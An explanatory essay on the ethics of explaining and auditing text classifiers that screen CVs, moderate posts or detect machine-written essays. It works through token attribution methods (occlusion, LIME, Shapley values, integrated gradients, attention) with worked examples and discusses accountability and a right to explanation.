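# The ethics of explaining and auditing text classifiers that help decide about people

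## What is a text classifier, and who needs its decisions explained?

A text classifier is a computer program that reads a text and assigns it a label or a score. The most familiar example is the spam filter. Other classifiers inform decisions that affect the person who wrote the text. Employers use them to score or rank job applications before a recruiter opens any. Social media companies use them to flag posts for suspected threats, fraud or hate speech, and then remove the posts or pass them to a moderator. Schools and universities use detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote a student's essay. These detectors are classifiers with two labels, human and machine.

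In each of these uses, a person can lose something because of a score and may want to know why. One popular way to explain the score is to use software that marks the words behind it. How good that explanation is depends on how the score was produced, who is asking, and whether the marked words affected the score as the marking suggests.

### From a text to a decision

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give two reasons why models tend not to use whole words. Some languages, including Chinese and Thai, put no spaces between words, and new words keep appearing however large the vocabulary. Smaller pieces can be combined to represent a word that never occurred in training. A common word is therefore often a single token, while a rare surname may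 be split into several. A tool that scores tokens scores each of these pieces separately, so it may highlight only part of a name.

The next step turns the text into numbers and the numbers into a score. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a short review that calls a film hokey and second-rate but also enjoyable. Their small model describes the review by six features and multiplies each by a weight. The weights in this example are illustrative, but in real use a training procedure finds them from examples labelled by hand.

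| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Length (natural logarithm of 66 words and punctuation marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
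| Constant term | | | +0.1 |

The contributions add up to $z = 0.83$. A squashing function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.70, which the model's users read as the probability that the review is positive. Because 0.70 is above the threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the review "positive".

Someone has to choose that threshold, and if they set it at 0.75, the same review with the same score gets the label "negative". The choice can matter a great deal. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a classifier trained on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It labels each case with the articles of the human rights convention that the applicant says a state violated. The researchers set a separate threshold for each article, from 0.05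 to 0.95, because a fixed 0.5 would have missed nearly every case under the rarest articles. Their model also had a limit of 512 tokens, which about 80% of the documents exceeded, so they gave it only the first 256 tokens and the last 256, and the middle of a long document could not affect the result. Similarly, a job applicant may be rejected partly because of what is in her letter and partly because of a cut-off or length limit that someone else chose, and highlighting the letter shows only the first of these reasons.

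The film-review model is unusual in that anyone can read it. Recent classifiers learn their own features, which consist of very many unnamed internal numbers. Developers build these classifiers in two main ways. They can train a fairly small language model, such as one of the BERT family, further on labelled examples of one task. Or they can prompt a large general-purpose language model, which means giving it an instruction in ordinary language such as "Read this cover letter and answer suitable or unsuitable".

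Which form works better depends on the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that BERT-type models trained for the task matched and often beat prompted ones, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most of the prompted models matched or beat the trained one at judging sentiment, but the trained ones beat most of the prompted models at sorting texts by genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Newer language models may change these comparisons, but deployers will probably keep using both forms for some time.

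Anyone who has a trained classifier can inspect its weights and usually get a probability from it. A prompted model often runs on a supplier's servers, where the organisation using it cannot inspect it, and it may return only a word. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a prompted model may not be able to explain why it chose a class, even though it will write out a reason if asked.

### When a decision is consequential

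If a spam filter misfiles a newsletter, the recipient can move it back, and few people would demand an explanation. A decision is consequential when much is at stake for the person, when it is hard to reverse, and when the person cannot reasonably go elsewhere. Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists similar factors for deciding whether a new use of AI is high-risk. They include the intensity of the possible harm, whether people can reasonably opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Another factor is the imbalance of power between the person and the organisation, which is usually large when the organisation controls the software and the person receives only a rejection.

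These are matters of degree, and a decision can rank high on one and low on another. An applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another, but may be rejected again if that employer uses the same product. A platform can restore a deleted post within the day, but that doesn't help if the post announced a demonstration that morning. A student can't take her essay to a different university for a second opinion, and a finding of misconduct may affect her for years.

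A classifier can determine what happens to people even when a human formally makes the decision. If 2,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the fifty letters that the classifier ranks highest, the other 1,950 applicants are rejected on the basis of the ranking alone.

### Four parties and their questions

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom. They distinguish six roles around a machine learning system, from the people who build it to the people whose data was used to train it. When a classifier helps decide about people, most of the questions come from the decision subject, the reviewer, the deployer and the auditor.

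The decision subject is the person about whom the organisation decides. She wants to know what she can contest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, divide her interest into understanding the decision, having grounds to challenge it, and knowing what to change to get a different result next time. An explanation can serve one of these and fail the others. Being told that her letter was "a weak match" gives her a reason of sorts but nothing to dispute. If she learns that the classifier counted a gap in her employment against her, she can reply that the gap was parental leave, or that there was no gap.

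The reviewer is the person in the organisation who sees the output and may overrule it. Reviewers need help telling wrong outputs from right ones, which is why *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim for decision-makers as appropriate trust, rather than as much trust as possible. Some employees look like reviewers but have no power to overrule the output, and an explanation will not help them do so. In a loan example from Tomsett and colleagues, the employee who deals with the applicant only passes on a result, because more senior staff have already settled how the output becomes a decision.

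The deployer is the organisation that uses the classifier. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, quote the AI Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in personal non-professional activity. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, though one company can be both. The deployer wants to know whether the system works across thousands of cases. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a deployer may want an explanation to show whether the system can inform its employees' decisions and lower costs, while the people affected may want to learn whether it discriminates.

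An auditor examines the system against a stated standard and reports the result. A single output is seldom enough to show whether the system breaks a rule. Tomsett and colleagues, who call this role the examiner, point out that an auditor may want to feed the system new inputs and watch what changes, and that investigating a past decision requires the system to respond exactly as it did at the time. That requirement is hard to meet if the classifier is a prompted language model that its supplier has since replaced.

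A single explanation does not serve everyone, and the tools developed mainly around engineers and data scientists. Interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that they were the main users of explanations of single outputs, which they used to check models before release; the people affected rarely saw them. Practice may have changed since, but a display built for debugging does not necessarily suit someone making a complaint. The parties also have opposed interests. In an example from Tomsett and colleagues, a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the system will game it. With a text classifier, applicants who learn which phrases raise the score will add them to their letters.

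### What an explanation can look like

Suppose a classifier rejects an application whose cover letter includes the sentence "I managed a warehouse team of twelve, then spent two years caring for my father." The explanation could take any of four forms.

- A token-level explanation gives each token a score or highlight meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Here "two", "years" and "caring" appear in dark red, as counting towards rejection, and "managed" in green.
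- A rationale is a subset of the text offered as the reason: "spent two years caring for my father".
- A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would alter the outcome: "Without the words about the two years, the classifier would have accepted the letter."
- A written explanation gives reasons in sentences: "The applicant has relevant experience but has recently been out of work."

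The four explanations make different claims. The highlight indicates how much the marked text influenced the decision. A rationale, as defined in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), is a short, coherent piece of the input that suffices for the same prediction, so that piece of the letter alone should still lead to a rejection. In the paper's design, one component selects the fragments and a second makes the prediction from those fragments alone. Most explanation tools are instead post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has decided.

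A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. Such an explanation doesn't require describing how the model works internally, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the altered input. It can be true even if the classifier's criteria are foolish, because it describes only the model. Several different changes may each reverse a decision, so someone has to choose which to report. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest is not always the most helpful, since some things are easier for a person to change than others. In a text, the smallest change might be a comma, and the applicant would learn something about the classifier from that, but probably not what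 she wanted to know.

Written explanations are the loosest of the four. A prompted language model can explain its own answer in writing, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts highlights and counterfactuals as forms of self-explanation too. The written explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Convincing is one thing, accurate another

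In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible.

The film review shows how a plausible explanation can be badly misleading about a decision. The classifier labelled the review positive, and highlighting "enjoyable", "great" and "nice" as the explanation would satisfy most readers, because those are good reasons to call a review positive. But in the table, the positive words added 7.5, while the negative words and the "no" took away 11.2, so the review's praise and blame alone would have produced a negative label. The label was positive mainly because of the review's length, with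 some help from the pronouns. If the same counts had occurred in a review of 20 words and punctuation marks instead of 66, the label would have been "negative".

Anyone can catch the error here because the model is small enough to check by hand. With a large network, a reader can only judge whether the highlight looks right, and that judgement reflects how plausible the explanation is, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

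Explanations can also help people work better without reflecting the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. A reviewer might find such a tool useful, but it would be worthless to a decision subject who wants to contest the reasons, since the reasons are invented.

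Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation loses some accuracy by simplifying, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. They think it is dangerous not to say whether a tool offers faithfulness or plausibility. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

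### Explaining a decision and auditing a system

Technical writers call an explanation that concerns only one letter, as in the warehouse example, a local explanation. Hummel and colleagues contrast it with a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. An audit checks the system against a standard, for instance that men and women with equal qualifications should fare equally. It may not use explanations at all, because it can be enough to compare acceptance rates or submit pairs of letters that differ only in the first name.

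Local explanations, however many, are not a substitute for an audit. A classifier might reject a hundred letters, each with a plausible explanation highlighting thin experience, and still have accepted equally thin letters from other people. El Kacemi and colleagues give some evidence from a legal classifier that explanations can change without the classifier becoming fairer. They trained a second version with a penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes in the model. In all five training runs, the top-scored tokens became less able to reproduce the prediction by themselves, but the disparities between demographic groups did not shrink. This result covers one type of model and one collection of judgments, so it does not settle how explanations and fairness relate elsewhere, but it is a good reason to measure fairness directly.

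An audit of group outcomes also doesn't explain individual decisions. An auditor may establish, with excellent data, that a hiring classifier accepts carers and non-carers at the same rate, but an applicant who spent two years looking after her father still won't know why it rejected her.

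## How is a token-level explanation computed, and what does it claim?

Unlike the film-review model, a neural network has no column of contributions. Software that highlights the network's input has to construct one, either by altering the text and recording the new scores or by using numbers from inside the network. The several methods for doing this can give different results for the same decision, even when none contains a mistake.

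### One CV in four versions

Suppose an employer scores CVs with a classifier and interviews every applicant who scores at least 0.50. One CV mentions a "women's chess club" and "Smith College", a women's college in Massachusetts. It scores 0.40, so the applicant gets no interview. An analyst then makes three copies of the CV, replacing the first phrase with neutral wording in one, the second phrase in another, and both in the third. Every other word stays the same.

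| "women's chess club" | "Smith College" | Score | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.40 | no |
| present | replaced | 0.40 | no |
| replaced | present | 0.40 | no |
| replaced | replaced | 0.70 | yes |

The example is invented, but a real classifier could plausibly behave this way. Either phrase alone lowers the score by 0.30, and both together lower it no further. For this choice of neutral wording, the four scores completely describe how the two phrases affect the result. A token-level explanation has to reduce them to two numbers, one per phrase, so it loses some information.

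### Occlusion

The simplest method is to replace one token and record the change:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Let $f(x)$ be the score of the full text and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ the score after the analyst replaces token $i$. If $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$ is positive, the token raised the score, given that every other word was there. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) set out an early version of this method for language models, in which the analyst erases words, phrases or parts of the network's internal representation and records the effect on the decision.

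In the CV, each phrase gets $0.40 - 0.40 = 0$, so a highlighting tool would leave both uncoloured. The zeros correctly show that changing either phrase alone makes no difference. But changing both raises the score to 0.70, so together the phrases lower the score by 0.30 and lose the applicant the interview. It would be a serious mistake to take the zeros to mean that the phrases played no part.

An analyst could look for such cases by occluding pairs of tokens. For a letter of 300 tokens, ordinary occlusion takes 301 runs of the classifier, but occluding every pair would add 44,850 more, and some effects may involve three or more tokens.

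### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The software makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results by choosing the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

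In this formula, $z_i$ is 1 if the copy keeps word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes copies count less the further they are from the original, where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The software also limits how many words can have a non-zero coefficient, so that people can read the result. A coefficient $w_i$ means that, among these altered copies, keeping word $i$ is associated with a change of about $w_i$ in the score.

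With only two phrases, the analyst can use all four versions of the CV. If the versions have equal weight, each phrase gets a coefficient of −0.15. If the original has a weight of 1, the copies with one phrase replaced 0.5 each, and the copy with both replaced 0.1, each phrase gets −0.06. The coefficients shrink, even though the classifier is the same, because only the copy with both phrases replaced shows their effect, and it has the least weight because it is furthest from the original.

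A linear model doesn't fit this classifier well. The equal-weight version predicts 0.325 for the real CV, which the classifier scored at 0.40. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model where the classifier is highly non-linear, and they suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing that estimate to the user.

Theoretical work on LIME gives it qualified support. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true slopes of the function being explained if that function is linear, but they also found that poor settings can make LIME miss important features. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reached similarly favourable results on text for linear models and simple decision trees, but neural classifiers are neither of these. Because the software picks the copies at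 random, two runs can also produce different coefficients for the same letter. This is one reason *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a text, the analyst starts with every token replaced and puts the tokens back one at a time. The effect of a token is the change in score when it returns. That effect may depend on which tokens are already back, so the method averages it over every possible order:

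$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $S$ is a set of tokens already present, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

The CV has two phrases and therefore two orders.

| Order | Effect of "women's chess club" | Effect of "Smith College" |
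|---|---|---|
| Chess club first | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |
| Smith College first | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Occlusion gives 0 and Shapley values give −0.15, and both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures the effect of changing only this phrase, while Shapley values divide the 0.30 between the phrases.

The Shapley values are also easy to misuse. Removing "Smith College" alone would leave the applicant's score at 0.40, so she still wouldn't get an interview. But if she sees −0.15 beside the phrase, she might add it back to her score, get 0.55, and wrongly conclude that she would have had an interview without it. The −0.15 is an average of −0.30 and 0, and no single edit to this CV changes the score by that amount. Both phrases had to change for her to get the interview, and she can't learn this from either set of numbers.

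Shapley values are justified mathematically because no other rule has all four of these properties: the values add up to the whole difference, interchangeable tokens get equal values, a token that never changes anything gets zero, and if two scores are added together, so are their Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP software, applied this uniqueness result to all additive explanations, meaning those that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions. But the proof takes $v(S)$ as given, so it doesn't determine what should stand in for a missing phrase.

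Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because a text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ sets of tokens, more than a million for a text of 20. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about that length, so the software usually works from a sample of the sets. One common version, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with weights chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the software could try every set.

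### Gradients and integrated gradients

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need only the ability to submit texts and see scores. Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculus gives the rate at which the score $F$ would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. A common way to turn these rates into one score per token is to multiply each by the number itself and add up the results:

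$$\phi_i = \sum_{d} x_{id}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{id}}$$

where $x_{id}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. The rates describe the slope of the score at this exact text.

The slope can be zero even when a token mattered a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

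Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the slopes on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The software scores each token by adding up this quantity over the numbers in the token's embedding. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so each is a share of the difference between the model's outputs for the real text and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and they advise developers to check that it does.

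To apply this to the CV, let $w$ (the chess club) and $s$ (Smith College) run from 0, where the phrase is absent, to 1, where it is present. The function $F = 0.70 - 0.30(w + s - ws)$ reproduces all four scores in the table. Its gradients at the real CV are both zero, and integrated gradients gives −0.15 to each phrase. But $F = 0.70 - 0.30(w + s^2 - ws^2)$ also reproduces all four scores, and integrated gradients then gives −0.20 to the chess club and −0.10 to Smith College.

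So two classifiers could give the same output for every version of the CV and still get different explanations, because they respond differently to half-present phrases that no applicant could submit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that networks computing the same function get the same attributions, but their outputs must also match on these in-between inputs. A developer studying the network might want to know how it responds to such inputs, but it is harder to see why an applicant should care.

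Even when the in-between values are known, there may be no fact about which way of dividing the credit is right. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, as the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to $x_1$, since it is the smaller number throughout, while Shapley values give each input half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. They also claimed that integrated gradients was unique in certain respects. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples, and proves uniqueness from other sets of assumptions. Choosing a method then becomes a matter of choosing assumptions, which is some progress but does not settle which method is right.

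### Attention weights

Most current language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. At each point where this happens, the model computes a weight for every token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

The vector $q$ belongs to the position collecting information, $k_t$ belongs to the token that may supply it, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. The weight is token $t$'s share of the mixture at that position. Software can display the weight as a highlight with almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated it.

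Attention weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so they cannot show whether a token counted for or against the applicant. A weight of 0.3 on "women's" could accompany a higher score, a lower score or no change. Nor can the attention weights be worked out from the four scores in the CV example. A large model computes many sets of attention weights across many layers, so somebody has to pick one set or decide how to combine them.

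*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mathematically compares attention with gradient and LIME explanations for one kind of text classifier. LIME's coefficients depend on the attention weights, the content each token passes on, and what the final layer does with that content. If later stages cancel a token's influence, LIME can reflect that even though the attention weight stays positive. The paper treats this as an advantage of LIME, which seems right, at least when the purpose is to explain a score. Researchers still dispute how much attention can explain, and the answer depends on tests of faithfulness rather than on the formula.

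### What the analyst chooses

Choosing a method still leaves several settings open, and three of them matter especially for text.

The 0.70 in the CV example depends on what the analyst wrote in place of the two phrases. If she had deleted "Smith College" instead of naming another college, the applicant would have appeared to have no degree, and the classifier might have scored the CV lower for that. The attribution would then have mixed the effect of going to Smith with the effect of going to college at all.

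By default, software usually replaces a removed token with a blank or a special symbol. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) argues against deleting the token, because deletion shifts the positions of the remaining tokens and disturbs the attention between them. It also rejects the mask symbol, which many models learned in training to fill with a suitable word, and prefers the symbol for an unknown word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages over words that a language model considers likely in that position. In its examples, replacing tokens with zeros gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to", but averaging did not. For the CV, though, a language model that has read "women's chess club" might well replace one women's college with another.

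Integrated gradients has the same problem with its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zeros as the baseline for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask symbol, because it appeared constantly during its model's training, and points out that models trained to predict the next word have no comparable baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, the mask symbol, the padding symbol and an average embedding as candidates.

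The way tokens are removed affects some results more than others. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting one token reduced accuracy by between 1 and 5 percentage points on three tasks, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, reduced it by 16 to 26. LIME's coefficients therefore depend partly on a classifier's outputs for texts that it classifies less accurately. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared two ways of masking tokens in text-generation models and found little difference for the larger model, Mistral 7B. For a hate-speech classifier, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) found that the mask symbol and model-written replacements gave different values but the same overall trends. This is reassuring for a researcher interested in the trends, but an applicant has only the values for her own text, which can change with the method used.

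Occlusion can give different results for the same classifier and CV, depending on how much text the analyst replaces at once. Suppose a CV says, "I studied at Smith College and captained the women's chess club." If the analyst replaces the whole sentence with a neutral version, occlusion gives −0.30. If she replaces "Smith College" and "women's chess club" one at a time, it gives 0 for each.

An analyst can also score small units and then combine the scores, but she needs a rule for doing so. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest score among the pieces of a word, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get a sentence score. Suppose a tokenizer splits a surname into three pieces with scores of +0.10, −0.08 and −0.05. The surname helped the applicant under the first rule (+0.10) but hurt her slightly under the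 second (−0.01). Altering the whole unit directly avoids this problem. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, on word-based tasks, altering whole words gave much more reliable results than adding up finer scores, though its models classified recordings, not written text.

**The scale of the output.** A classifier's score can be a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. In the film-review example, 0.83 was the log-odds and 0.70 the probability. Both scales rank texts in the same order, but they can differ on how much a phrase's effect varies between texts. In the CV example, the fall in probability from 0.70 to 0.40 is a fall of 1.25 in log-odds. The same fall in log-odds would take an applicant at 0.99 only to 0.97. A phrase with a constant effect in log-odds can therefore decide the outcome for a borderline applicant while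 barely changing a strong applicant's probability.

The ranking of tokens can also change with the scale used for the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explained the same output token three times, using its raw score, its log-probability and its probability. The correlations between the three rankings of input tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. This is relevant to a prompted classifier that answers with a word such as "unsuitable", because its answer is also made of output tokens. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also shows that the order of important features can change between log-odds and probability.

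The scale matters again if the analyst averages over several replacements. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a model whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2. Averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

### Why the choices belong in the explanation

Sarpong and Commey classify all these methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, what path leads from one to the other, which altered copies count as nearby, and what rule divides the quantity that some methods pass back through the network's layers. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. In their simplest example, a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit when the baseline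 is (0, 0), but gives the second input all of it when the baseline is (1, 0).

They propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports such scores, and say that the research community has not ratified it as a standard. A completed checklist for the Shapley values in the CV example could look like this.

| Item | What the analyst would report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The classifier's version and training data; the probability of "interview" |
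| 2. Unit and display | Two phrases; signed scores without rescaling |
| 3. Reference | The same CV with neutral wording for both phrases, quoted in full |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Neutral wording replaces the phrase; all other words stay |
| 5. Path or sampling | Both orders of adding the phrases |
| 6. Mathematical properties | The scores add up to −0.30; interchangeable phrases get equal scores |
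| 7. Approximation | None, since the analyst scored all four versions |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the scores change when she randomises the model's weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measured result for each |
| 10. Known failure modes | One phrase is enough for the full effect, so −0.15 does not predict the result of a single edit |

The first seven items let someone else reproduce the numbers and know what they mean. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a zero beside "Smith College" means that the classifier ignored the phrase or that another phrase was enough to lower the score without it. An employer who wanted to show that the phrase was harmless could use phrase-by-phrase occlusion and report the zero without stating anything false. That is probably the best argument for requiring the choices to appear next to the scores, and for making them before anyone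 sees the results.

Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that when two methods rest on different choices, any disagreement between them reflects those choices, not the model. This seems slightly too strong. In the CV example, occlusion and Shapley values disagree only because the classifier treats the two phrases as substitutes. If each phrase had lowered the score by 0.15 regardless of the other, both methods would have given each phrase −0.15. An analyst who knows both definitions can therefore learn something about the classifier from the gap between 0 and −0.15, but someone who sees only one of the two highlighted CVs cannot.

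The checklist also has no item for the decision threshold. If the cut-off had been 0.35 instead of 0.50, all four versions of the CV would have led to an interview, but every attribution computed from the scores would have been the same.

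## What is a person owed when a classifier helps decide about them?

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability, in the narrow sense, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for instance, can usually only recommend a remedy, and they rely on parliament to press for it.

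Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his definition also fits an employer that screens CVs with a classifier. The employer is the actor, because software has no obligations and cannot be fined. If the employer answers a complaint with "the system rejected you", it has not yet explained or justified its decision.

Suppose an employer emails an applicant her CV with two phrases highlighted in red, from an address that doesn't accept replies. She learns something from this, but Bovens holds that transparency is not enough for accountability, because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. The highlighted CV can become part of an account if she can reply and a reviewer with the power to change the result has to answer her.

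Highlighted words suit an exchange between a job applicant and an employer because the applicant wrote them and knows more about them than the employer does. She can correct an error, for example if the software marked "2009" because the employer's scanner misread the "2019" on her CV. She can add context, such as that she left a job after three months because it was a three-month contract. Or she can say that a phrase, such as "women's chess club", has nothing to do with the job.

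Lists of weighted words closely resemble what Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call feature-highlighting explanations. They use the term for both counterfactual explanations and the "principal reasons" approach from US credit law. According to the paper, advocates of explanation hope it will help people navigate the rules that govern their lives and recognise when to contest a decision. A highlighted CV might do both, provided the marked words affected the score.

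### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An applicant who asks why she didn't get an interview may want to know what led to the result, what rule the employer applies, or why anyone should think the rule is a good one. The table gives the answers for the CV that mentioned a women's chess club and Smith College, assuming that the two phrases affect other CVs in the same way.

| What she wants | A full answer | What a list of weighted words provides |
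|---|---|---|
| An explanation of this decision | The CV scored 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.50. With neutral wording in place of both phrases it would have scored 0.70. | One number per phrase, which depends on the method, and no cut-off |
| An explanation of the rule | Either phrase lowers a score by 0.30 and both together lower it no further. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.50. | A clue from one CV |
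| A justification of using the rule | A reason why a women's club or college bears on someone's ability to do the job | No reason, though the marked phrases may prompt her to ask for one |

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, distinguishes kinds of explanation that are easily confused. An intentional explanation gives the agent's motives. A causal explanation may mention no motive, as when someone fails to collect a friend from the airport because of illness. A normative explanation gives the considerations that count in favour of the action. A list of the words a classifier weighted is at best a causal explanation, so it can be entirely accurate even when nobody could defend the decision.

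This is why Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue, in *All you need is…. justification*, that people who want decisions they can challenge need justifiable AI, and that pursuing transparent AI for that purpose would be a mistake. The CV example supports part of this. Even if the employer had published every weight in its classifier, it would still have passed the applicant over because of a chess club. She could reasonably complain that the employer never considered her application on its merits, and more transparency would not address that complaint.

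But a justification can also give a reason that played no part in the decision. The employer might write that other applicants had more relevant experience. That could be true, and a good reason to prefer them, even though experience made no difference to this result. Someone has to know what changed the score to find out whether the employer's reason actually affected the decision. So a justification that the applicant can rely on seems to need an explanation behind it, whether or not she sees that explanation.

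### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used the results when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain to them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure that it could not explain. Vredenburgh takes up her question and argues for a right to explanation from three premises:

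1. People have a weighty interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules that they live under, plan their conduct around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
3. Explanations come at a tolerable cost, meaning a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.

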